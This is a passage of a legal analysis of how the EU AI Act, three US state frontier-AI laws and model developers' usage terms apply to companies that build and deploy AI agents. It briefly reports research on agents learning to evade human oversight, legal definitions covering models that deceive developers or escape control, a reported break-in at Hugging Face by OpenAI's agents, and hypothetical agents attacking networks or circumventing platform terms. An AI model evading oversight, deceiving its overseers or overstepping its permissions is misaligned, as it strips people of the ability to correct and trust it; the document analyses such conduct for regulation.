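The duty of human oversight fits agents worst. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice their tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

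Article 14 allows oversight to vary with the risk and the system's autonomy, so it doesn't require a person to approve every tool call. If an agent reads 400 job applications in ten minutes, a manager who checked every step would save little time, but one who saw only the final shortlist couldn't tell whom the agent had rejected by mistake. The builder could show the manager a sample of rejected applications with the evidence behind each score, and pause the agent before it sends any rejection. This would probably work for recruitment, where a day's delay is harmless, but would be less useful for an agent that has to act within seconds.

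Nannini and colleagues raise a deeper objection to relying on oversight, which is that agents may learn to evade it. This risk arises because developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks. A stop button helps only if the person using it can tell that something is wrong. The builder of a recruitment agent has limited ability to test for such behaviour, because it can't inspect how the developer trained the model.

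An agent's behaviour can also change after the builder has assessed it, even if nobody at the builder edits anything. A recruitment agent might save a note that the employer rejected three candidates from one university, and then rank later candidates from there lower. If the original assessment did not cover a change and the change affects compliance, the Act treats it as a "substantial modification" and requires a new assessment.

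Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose drift is untraceable can't currently satisfy the Act. Builders can still comply by making drift traceable. They can keep the model version fixed, log every change to memory and rerun their tests on a schedule. They can also turn memory off, though this makes the agent somewhat less useful. The conclusion poses the biggest problem for agents that choose their own tools and learn continually across many customers, because the builder could log everything and still not know which change caused a bad decision.

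Harmonised technical standards should eventually specify what is enough for builders to comply. Several were still confidential working drafts when Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, and the European standards bodies were aiming to finish that year. The paper cites a warning from The Future Society, a policy organisation, that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Since builders who follow harmonised standards are legally presumed to comply, weak standards would let them formally satisfy Article 14 without much real human oversight.

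Besides oversight and logs, Article 26 requires the employer to follow the builder's instructions, monitor the agent and suspend it if it appears to present a risk. The employer must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. A large company's personnel department can do all this, but for a shop with one vacancy, it would be more work than reading the applications without the agent.

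### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), a company becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties if it puts its name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

A user can change an agent's purpose without any programming. If the shopkeeper tells her stock-ordering agent to read forty applications for a weekend job and pick five people to interview, her shop may become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system, responsible for its risk management, documentation and testing.

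It is unclear whether one instruction is enough. The builder's materials define the intended purpose and the shopkeeper has not changed them, so a court could treat her request as misuse of a stock-ordering agent. But the rule would achieve little if it applied only to companies that rewrite such materials. The case for applying the rule is much stronger when a business uses a platform such as HubSpot's to set up a permanent hiring agent for its managers. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

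Once the duties move to the customer, the original builder is no longer the provider of that particular system but must help the new provider. Article 25(2), as amended by the European Parliament and Council, requires the builder to supply technical documentation where relevant, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The builder does not have to help if it has "clearly specified" that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

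One sentence in the stock-ordering company's terms might therefore end its duty to help. This is fair to the company, which never offered a recruitment tool, but it means the shop must prove the safety of software it didn't write and can't inspect. Reed and colleagues criticise this same mismatch between duty and knowledge. The effect is close to a ban, because a shop that can't document the agent can't lawfully use it for hiring.

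Article 25(4) requires the builder of a high-risk agent and the companies that supply its model or tools to agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the builder will receive. For rented models this will probably mean standard terms written by the developer, since a ten-person company has little power to negotiate with OpenAI. The exemption for suppliers of free, open-source tools doesn't cover general-purpose models. Read literally, the rule therefore requires the developer of an open-weight model to have a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk agent on it, including companies it doesn't know about. The rule also depends on knowing the suppliers in advance, but an agent may find and use a new online service in the middle of a task.

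The Omnibus extended fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover to breaches of either cooperation duty. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so a builder with an annual turnover of €1 million would face a fine of at most €30,000 for refusing to cooperate.

### The postponement and its exception

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The European Parliament and Council blamed the postponement on late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records that the Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the Annex III duties would have begun.

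If the ten-person company launches its recruitment agent before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply to the agent only if its design later changes significantly. Later copies of the same type and model are treated the same way, as long as at least one copy was lawfully sold before the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

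This exception makes more sense for a machine that stays the same for ten years than for an agent. An agent's builder will often want to replace the underlying model, and will have to if the model's developer withdraws it. A regulator would have good reason to call that a significant change, though the Omnibus gives no examples involving agents. Until the question is settled, a builder with an older agent has some incentive to delay improvements, including ones that would make it safer.

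### What applies already

Article 5 prohibits certain practices regardless of a system's risk class, and most of its bans have applied since February 2025. For agents, the European Commission singles out the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability, and says builders may need to design safeguards into an agent to comply. The manipulation ban covers effects as well as aims, so an agent that sells expensive loans by deceiving frightened customers could break it even if its builder never asked for deception. The harm must be significant, however, so pressure to make a small extra purchase would not qualify.

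From 2 December 2026, two bans from the Omnibus apply to AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and to those that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks a ban if the system's purpose is to generate such material, or if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A builder that connects an image generator to a general assistant therefore can't protect itself by describing the product as an office tool. The bans regulate capabilities much more directly than the high-risk rules do, but they cover a very narrow set of harms.

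Article 50's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, and they cover ordinary agents. If an AI system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If the stock-ordering agent emails a wholesaler's sales representative to ask for a discount, the ten-person company must make sure the representative is told. The duty does not apply when the agent fills in an order form that no human reads, because the rule is meant to keep people from mistaking software for a person. It does not entitle a website's operator to be told that a visitor is an agent.

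Providers must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. Read literally, this duty covers the text of an order email, although the Act exempts standard editing and output that does not substantially alter what the deployer supplied. Systems on the market before August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to comply. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the extra time does not apply to the other transparency duties.

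Deployers have fewer duties under Article 50. They must disclose deepfakes, and they must disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A shop that uses an agent to buy drinks will rarely produce either kind of content.

Article 4 originally required both the builder and the shop to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. The Omnibus weakened this, so they must now take measures to support that understanding but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. None of these rules requires the stock-ordering company to set a spending limit, keep a record of purchases or ask the shopkeeper before it pays.

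### Who supervises an agent

The AI Office has exclusive authority over the provider when one company or group developed both the model and the system. The Omnibus makes exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and for certain systems provided by financial institutions, law enforcement and border authorities. National authorities supervise these exceptions and nearly all agents built on rented models. A builder that trained its model heavily enough to pass the one-third modifier test would presumably come under the AI Office's supervision, because it would then provide both the model and the system.

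An agent's provider and deployer may have different supervisors. The AI Office supervises OpenAI for ChatGPT Agent, but a national authority supervises a shop that uses the agent, because the Office's exclusive authority covers deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group. An investigation into a biased hiring decision could therefore involve both authorities, with the Office examining the agent's design and the national authority examining how the employer used it.

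The European Parliament and Council gave the Office powers to inspect premises, order access to a system and make a provider's commitments binding. The Office can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. A national authority that suspects OpenAI of breaking the system rules must send the Office a reasoned request and can't take over the case itself. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act.

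## Whether the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws cover companies that build or deploy agents

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most advanced AI models, and all three laws place duties on the companies that train those models. A company that rents such a model and connects it to tools has no duties under any of the three. A company that fine-tunes one may have duties, because on one reading even a small amount of training makes it a frontier developer.

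### Renting a model under SB 53

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, and New York and Illinois copied most of its definitions. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a "foundation model" as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained a frontier model or begun to. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

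Every frontier developer has four duties:

- Publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, covering such things as the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use.
- Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.
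- Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models.
- Let employees who work on these risks report dangers without retaliation.

A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must summarise its risk assessments in its transparency reports. It must send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

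The ten-person company with the stock-ordering agent hasn't trained a model, so none of this applies to it, regardless of its revenue, how many shops it serves or what its agent can do with a payment card. The company arguably does "deploy" a frontier model, because SB 53 uses that word for making a model available to others for use or for combination with other software. But only frontier developers have duties under the law when they deploy a model. A shop that uses the agent doesn't deploy a model in this sense, although it is the deployer under EU law.

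A subsidiary that only builds agents on its parent's model has not itself trained a frontier model, so belonging to a large group does not make it a frontier developer. Affiliates' revenue counts when deciding whether a frontier developer is a large one.

SB 53 applies when the same company develops the model and builds the agent, as with ChatGPT Agent. It also covers internal use. A large frontier developer's framework must address the risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer therefore can't argue, as it might under the EU's AI Act, that the rules don't apply because it hasn't released the model.

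### Which harms count

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's activities will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft.

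Agents matter most for the cyberattack and crime category, since a chatbot without tools can't steal anything. The builder and the deployer largely determine whether a person meaningfully oversees an agent. An agent builder that removes an approval step can therefore bring an attack within the definition, but only the model developer has to assess or report the risk.

SB 53 also excludes harm from a frontier model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Scaffolding counts as other software, so if a bug in the builder's payment code sent the same order a million times, the developer could argue that its model had issued the order only once. The exclusion is fair to developers, but SB 53 places no duties on the builder either, so nobody has to report a disaster of this kind under the law.

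The definition of a "critical safety incident" is also narrow. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Tampering with a model's weights, stealing them, or losing control of the model counts only if someone is injured or killed. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

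The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would be a hard case. If it injured no one and did less than a billion dollars of damage, OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself in the way the last category describes. The European Commission's guidance on cybersecurity breaches fits the incident more easily.

### Fine-tuning a model that is already above the threshold

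Under SB 53, the compute counted towards the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". In the earlier example, the stock-ordering company adds 10²² FLOP of fine-tuning to a model that took 5 × 10²⁶, for a total of 5.0001 × 10²⁶. The result is plainly a frontier model, but it is less clear whether the company is now a frontier developer.

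If all the compute used to train a model counts, regardless of who used it, then a company that fine-tunes a frontier model is itself a frontier developer. Fine-tuning is a form of training, so the company has trained a model whose total compute exceeds the threshold. Lawfare, a site that covers law and national security, thinks the statute leans toward this reading, but notes that the consequences are awkward. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, extensively, and might technically become a frontier developer if it fine-tuned Qwen for customer service. Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen, so neither Airbnb nor a regulator could tell whether the model exceeded the threshold.

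Under the other reading, only compute that the company itself used counts. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer also requires a model "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. The stock-ordering company used 10²² FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the required amount. If compute used by others counted, the words "has used" would be redundant, because anyone who has trained a frontier model has by definition trained one above the threshold. The clause also serves to cover training that a company has started but not finished, but that purpose explains only the words "intends to use".

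Other parts of the law support counting only the company's own compute. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions each year so that "frontier developer" applies to companies "who are themselves at the frontier". A travel company that adapts a Chinese model to answer customers' questions is not at the frontier. The legislature also found that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for lawmakers shortly before the final votes, describes the main targets as developers that use an extraordinarily large amount of compute and have over $500 million in revenue.

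This is the better reading, but it can leave a frontier model without a frontier developer. Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and an agent company then uses 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning to make the model better at using tools. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the result is a frontier model. But neither company has used 10²⁶ FLOP, so nobody must publish a transparency report or report incidents. Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally in line with its purposes, and a court could rely on that rule to count all the compute. This would place the duties on the agent company, whose training took the model over the threshold. The court might try to limit the duties to companies whose own training takes a model over the threshold, which would spare Airbnb, but the definition contains no such test.

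SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, offered an alternative. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* analysis describes a draft with a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, explains that a version below that threshold remained a derivative of the original.

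The table compares both readings of SB 53 with the draft. It assumes that any original model above 10²⁶ FLOP also cost more than $100 million to train, which the draft also requires.

| Original training (FLOP) | Agent company's own training (FLOP) | Frontier developer if all compute counts? | Frontier developer if only its own counts? | New covered model under the SB 1047 draft's fine-tuning test? |
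|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 0 (scaffolding only) | No | No | No |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²² | Yes | No | No |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | Yes |
| 8 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | No, because the original is not a covered model |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The draft's threshold would have made it much clearer whether the law covered a company that modified a model. A company that fine-tuned a model would have needed to know how much compute it had used itself and whether the original model was covered, but not exactly how much compute the original had used. Like the EU's one-third test, the threshold would still have missed a short training run that removes a model's safeguards.

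The disagreement matters much more to Airbnb than to a small agent builder. If the ten-person company became a frontier developer, it would have to publish the short transparency report, report critical incidents and follow the rules on whistleblowers and misleading statements. It would not need a framework or face SB 53's civil penalty, which applies only to large frontier developers. A company with over $500 million in revenue would have to assess catastrophic risk and publish a framework, and could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Such a company has good reason to ask its supplier for a model's compute figure before fine-tuning it.

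Using a developer's own fine-tuning service doesn't clearly avoid the problem. The builder could count as having "initiated the training" by ordering the job, even though it runs on the developer's computers. The outcome would still depend on whose compute counts.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed more from California's law. It applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California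 Makeover* (2026) notes that the law now tracks California's closely and defines a frontier model and a frontier developer the same way.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026), Illinois is the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor, who can see unredacted documents, checks whether the developer follows its framework and meets the law's other transparency requirements. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The audit does not cover agents that customers build on the developer's model.

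| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Covered party | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Trigger | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Same | Same |
| Main duties | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports, disclosure statement every two years | California's duties, plus an annual disclosure statement and an annual independent audit |
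| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty (large frontier developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Companies that fine-tune | No separate rule; the definition refers to compute "the person has used" | Same as California | No separate rule; slightly different wording |
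| Builders and deployers that train nothing | No duties | No duties | No duties |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a shorter definition than California's law. The definition covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" of the threshold. This wording also suggests that only the person's own compute counts, but the argument is a little weaker in Illinois because the definition omits the words "the person has used". A company that fine-tunes models and operates nationwide would have to consider both definitions.

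A court is very unlikely to apply the disclosure penalties in the New York and Illinois laws to a company that builds agents on a rented model, though clearer drafting would have avoided the question. Both laws require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the state, naming their owners and contacts. Both set a penalty of $1,000 a day if "any person" develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in the state without such a statement. Neither law defines "large frontier model", and a company that runs its agent on a rented model arguably operates that model. But the penalty is for failing to file a disclosure that the section requires, and the section requires one only from large frontier developers.

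The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules to implement the law. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including for information after a critical incident. It could probably make developers disclose more about how customers' agents contribute to incidents. Imposing duties directly on those customers would be harder, because the office's power is to implement existing provisions, none of which regulates companies that only build or use agents.

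### What agent companies may notice anyway

Agent builders can use the information that developers must publish. The stock-ordering company can learn from a transparency report what a new model is for and which general restrictions apply to it. If a large developer trained the model, the report also summarises the catastrophic risks the developer assessed and how outside evaluators were involved. These reports are less useful to builders than the documentation they can expect under EU law. A summary of weapons risks won't help the company decide whether its agent can safely read a wholesaler's web page, and developers may redact trade secrets and security details.

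A large developer's framework could affect builders more, because all three states can penalise the developer for breaking it. If a developer promises in its framework to monitor API customers for cyberattacks, it becomes legally obliged to do so, and may then ask builders for information or refuse some uses. None of the laws requires such a promise, so a developer that wants to limit its legal exposure could write a vaguer framework.

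Incident reporting depends on information that builders and deployers often hold. Suppose a security company builds an agent on a frontier model, and the agent attacks a hospital network without supervision. The model developer may have records of the requests the agent sent to the model. The builder knows what the scaffolding did with the model's responses, and the hospital knows who was hurt. These laws require only the developer to report the incident, but they do not require the builder or the hospital to tell the developer what happened.

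The deadlines make this worse because they start only when the developer learns of the incident. California allows 15 days from discovery. Illinois allows 72 hours from when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and New York's rule is much the same. A developer that hears nothing from its customers can therefore be unaware of an incident for months without breaching a deadline. It could require builders by contract to notify it promptly. All three states also provide a way for members of the public to report incidents, which a builder or a hospital could use voluntarily.

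New York's law expressly preserves a large frontier developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for the harm, so after an incident the developer may blame the builder. If the security company had switched off human approval, the developer would have an obvious argument. Whether the builder is liable depends on other law, but the clause gives the builder good reason to keep records of how it configured the agent.

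### California's voluntary audits

California came closer to regulating agents in September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. The first, SB 813, covers any AI "system or model" and has no compute threshold, so it could include the stock-ordering agent (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set out by January 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization" with recognised expertise in assessing AI risks. CIO Dive reports that the second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

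SB 813 expressly provides that companies that develop, deploy or operate AI do not have to hire one of these organisations. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, also describes the framework as voluntary.

An audit could still help a company in court. If someone claims that a defendant's "development, modification, or use" of AI caused harm, SB 813 makes an audit to a recognised standard relevant to the case, though not conclusive. "Modification" and "use" can describe what agent builders and deployers do, so they could benefit as well as model developers. Whether a company of ten people would pay for an audit depends on the price and on what customers or insurers demand. A large employer choosing between two recruitment agents might insist on an audit, while a shop buying a stock-ordering agent probably wouldn't.

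### Enforcement and federal law

Only California's attorney general can sue for civil penalties under SB 53. New York and Illinois also leave penalty suits to their attorneys general, and their laws rule out private lawsuits based on violations. Neither state can enforce its law before 2027. California's Office of Emergency Services must begin annual reports on incidents in January 2027, but these will combine and anonymise the information, and the underlying incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. The annual reports may therefore show how many incidents the office reviewed without revealing which involved another company's agent.

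Congress could replace these state laws with a federal one. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. In March 2026 Cooley described the California and New York laws as a state-led approach "in the absence of federal legislation". In September McNerney was still complaining that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to take the lead on assessing AI's safety risks.

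All three states have prepared for federal rules that add to state law without replacing it. California and New York can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own if it is at least roughly as strict. New York would also want copies of the reports. In Illinois, a company can satisfy the whole law by meeting a suitable federal standard, but that standard must include independent audits.

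Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws may already work as a national standard, because developers will offer the same frontier models in those states as everywhere else. Levi and colleagues describe the result as an emerging patchwork. Whether the laws form a standard or a patchwork hardly matters to agent companies while all three leave them out. The breadth of a federal preemption clause would matter more. Builders would lose little more than some public documents if Congress displaced only state rules on frontier developers, but a clause that barred states from regulating AI in general could also remove state rules that do bind builders and deployers.

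### Whether the scope is too narrow

Lawmakers narrowed SB 53 during its passage. They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, removed foundation models below the compute threshold from its scope and dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it, though some groups may not have had time to respond to the final amendments.

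Small companies are a good reason for caution. The stock-ordering company couldn't assess whether its rented model helps people design pathogens, and its agent gives it no particular reason to try. If every company that built on a frontier model had to write a catastrophic-risk framework, most would copy the developer's. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure and incident reporting leave room for experimentation while producing information that lawmakers need to write better rules later, but it raises concerns about how the law defines a frontier model.

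The argument against the narrow scope is that training compute and revenue don't measure what an agent can do. A company with ten employees could give a rented model control of equipment at hundreds of water plants and have no duties under SB 53, while a much larger company that had trained a frontier model and used it only to summarise documents would need a framework. The legislature accepted part of this objection when it found that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. But that finding concerns companies that develop models, so it doesn't cover a company that rents one.

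A duty to report only critical incidents would address much of the concern about small firms. Lawmakers could require builders and deployers to tell the model developer, or the state, when an agent contributes to an incident that already counts as critical under these laws. Nearly all of them would have nothing to report, because such incidents should be extremely rare, and developers would receive information that they currently have to obtain by contract. The duty would not cover smaller harms, such as a drained bank account, and reports would come too late to prevent the first disaster.

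In its annual review of California's definitions, the Department of Technology can recommend changes to "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Such changes could settle whether the law covers Airbnb's fine-tuning, but a duty for companies that train no models would need a new law.

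## Model developers' usage policies and API terms as rules for agent builders

The ten-person company with the stock-ordering agent has few duties under the EU's AI Act and none under the three American frontier laws. But it can't rent a model without accepting the developer's terms, some of which are stricter than anything the statutes currently require of agent builders. The developer largely decides whether to enforce these terms, and can do so by closing the company's account.

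### How a contract reaches the builder and its customers

A builder accepts the terms by clicking a button, signing an order form or using the service. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI made the builder responsible for all activity under the builder's account, including what customers do through the builder's product. The builder also promised not to let those customers break OpenAI's policies. Both clauses were still in the version OpenAI agreed for US government buyers in April 2026.

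OpenAI's rules can therefore affect a shopkeeper who has never dealt with OpenAI. If she uses her stock-ordering agent to send spam, OpenAI can ask the ten-person company to suspend her, and can restrict the company's own access if the company breaks the agreement by letting her continue. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also require builders to ensure that end users follow its API documentation. Anthropic's terms, in a 2025 copy for government purchasing, require customers to warn their users to check factual claims independently.

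Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who reach its Claude models through a cloud host or another company's software. A shopkeeper who uses such software is probably not bound by a policy she has never seen, so in practice Anthropic has leverage over the company that built it. Tool providers can be bound too. For example, a wholesaler that connects its catalogue to ChatGPT accepts OpenAI's terms for app developers, which incorporate OpenAI's usage policies.

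### What the terms require of an agent

All three large American developers hold their customers responsible for what agents do. Under Anthropic's policy, this includes actions that agents take "through tools, browsers, or connected systems". Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) make the builder "solely responsible" for the actions of agentic services, such as an API that lets a model operate a computer. OpenAI's service terms hold users of its own agent features responsible and require them to set appropriate limits and monitor their accounts when the agent buys things.

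These clauses assign responsibility but don't set out how a builder should design an agent. The rules on human approval are more specific. The table compares them with the other main terms, using OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November. The disclosure entry for Google relies on a machine-written summary of Google's prohibited-use policy from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

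| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Human review of high-stakes actions in areas such as employment, credit and critical infrastructure | Review by a qualified person of recommendations in areas such as hiring, credit and medicine | No automatic bypassing of requests for human confirmation |
| Disclosure | No deceit or impersonation | Agents that communicate directly with outside users must disclose that they are AI | No deceptive presentation of AI content as solely human work |
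| Hacking | Prohibited | Prohibited without the system owner's authorisation | Not addressed in the API terms; separate policy applies |
| Extra approval | National security uses and services that resell direct model access | Verification for reduced cyber or life-science safeguards | Possible review of applications with weaker safety settings |
| Training rival models on outputs | Prohibited, with agreed exceptions | Prohibited without authorisation | Prohibited to use the service to develop competing models |

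The approval rules apply to the recruitment agent from the earlier example because Anthropic's policy covers "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates". Before an employer acts on the agent's recommendation, a qualified person must meaningfully review it and have the authority to change it. Applicants must also be told that AI was used. Builders on Claude therefore have these duties about a year before the EU's high-risk rules begin.

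Anthropic's rule is also stricter than the EU's in one respect. Article 14 of the AI Act lets oversight vary with risk, so a manager might be able to check only a sample of rejected applications. Anthropic's policy, read literally, requires the manager to review every rejection. If the agent reads 400 applications, that requirement removes much of the reason for buying it, and many employers will be tempted to approve all the rejections at once.

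A developer can change its usage rules far more quickly than a legislature can change a law. In a 2025 update, Anthropic limited its high-risk requirements to outputs that reach consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. The current policy has no such limit and applies to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation.

The terms also cover a gap in California's SB 53, which would impose no duties on a small company that let a rented model control equipment at hundreds of water plants. If a model controls industrial equipment without human approval and a fault could injure people, Anthropic's policy requires that a qualified person be able to watch the equipment and stop it, and that a controller independent of the model enforce limits such as those on pressure and dose. OpenAI would require human review of high-stakes actions at water plants.

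The stock-ordering agent faces fewer restrictions. OpenAI lists financial activities among its sensitive areas, but only for steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or other consequential interests. A €300 drinks order for a shop probably doesn't. Anthropic's financial category covers investments and personal taxes, and it exempts business operations that don't involve advice or decisions about an individual. So neither policy requires the shopkeeper to approve an ordinary order.

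One of Anthropic's general prohibitions could still affect her agent. Customers may not use Claude to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". If a wholesaler's terms forbid automated purchases and the agent gets around them, the ten-person company may also be breaching its contract with Anthropic.

### Identity checks

A builder can obtain ordinary access without proving much about itself. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement required accurate account information and an email address for the person authorised to buy the service. Google requires builders who offer an application in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom to use its paid service, which means connecting a billing account. A billing account provides a payment trail but is a weaker check than verifying who owns and controls the company.

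Developers more closely check customers who want to use a model's more dangerous abilities. Anthropic's customers can apply for adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program, which have separate eligibility criteria. A security company might need adjusted safeguards to test its clients' networks, because the standard ones can block legitimate work that resembles an attack.

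Such checks make sense for hacking and biology, where the model's knowledge is itself dangerous, but they do little about risks that come from an agent's permissions. The ten-person company could give its agent an unlimited payment card without ever needing to apply for verification, because the model would only be making ordinary purchases.

Since November 2026, OpenAI has also required prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models. A company that only uses a model to power its own application, such as the stock-ordering company, is exempt. It is less clear whether platforms such as HubSpot's, where customers assemble their own agents on OpenAI models, need approval. They offer more than direct access, but their customers do much of the building.

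### From a suspicious request to a closed account

OpenAI once required builders to register their applications and wait for approval before launch. According to the changelog in its usage policies, it dropped the wait for approval in October 2022 and the registration requirement about two weeks later. It replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring. Like the other two model developers, it now relies mainly on detecting violations after a builder has gained access.

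Google monitors accounts by collecting billing history, IP addresses and records of when its safety filters were triggered. It also logs paying customers' prompts and the responses for a limited period, but only to detect violations of its prohibited-use policy and to make legally required disclosures.

Automated systems can block a dangerous output before the builder receives it. Anthropic notes that a block is not in itself evidence of a violation, which matters for security researchers and others whose legitimate work looks suspicious. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the customer or slow, limit, suspend or end the customer's access. The policy does not require Anthropic to take these steps in order.

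OpenAI's May 2025 agreement gave customers some protection against being cut off abruptly. OpenAI had to make reasonable efforts to warn a customer before suspending it, though it could act without notice where necessary. If it suspended a customer over a security emergency, it had to try to keep the suspension narrow and to restore access once the customer had fixed the problem. Before OpenAI could end the contract for a breach, the customer had 30 days to fix it.

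Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's usage policy commits the company to publishing how many accounts it closes or how many of those accounts belong to agent builders. Any totals a developer releases are self-reported. A rising number of bans could mean more abuse, better detection or a lower threshold for acting, and would not show how many violations the developer missed.

### What developers can't see

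This kind of enforcement works best when the violation is visible in the text the model receives or produces. If a builder uses a model to write phishing emails, the developer's classifiers can examine the request and the reply. If an agent attacks a network, its commands appear in the model's output, and the scaffolding normally sends the results back to the model.

Monitoring API logs works much less well for enforcing the rules on human approval. Anthropic's logs might show that a recruitment agent rejected 380 applicants, but not whether a manager read the list before the rejections went out. The builder's own software controls that step and need not send the model any record of it. Anthropic would probably have to ask the builder for records or wait for an applicant to complain.

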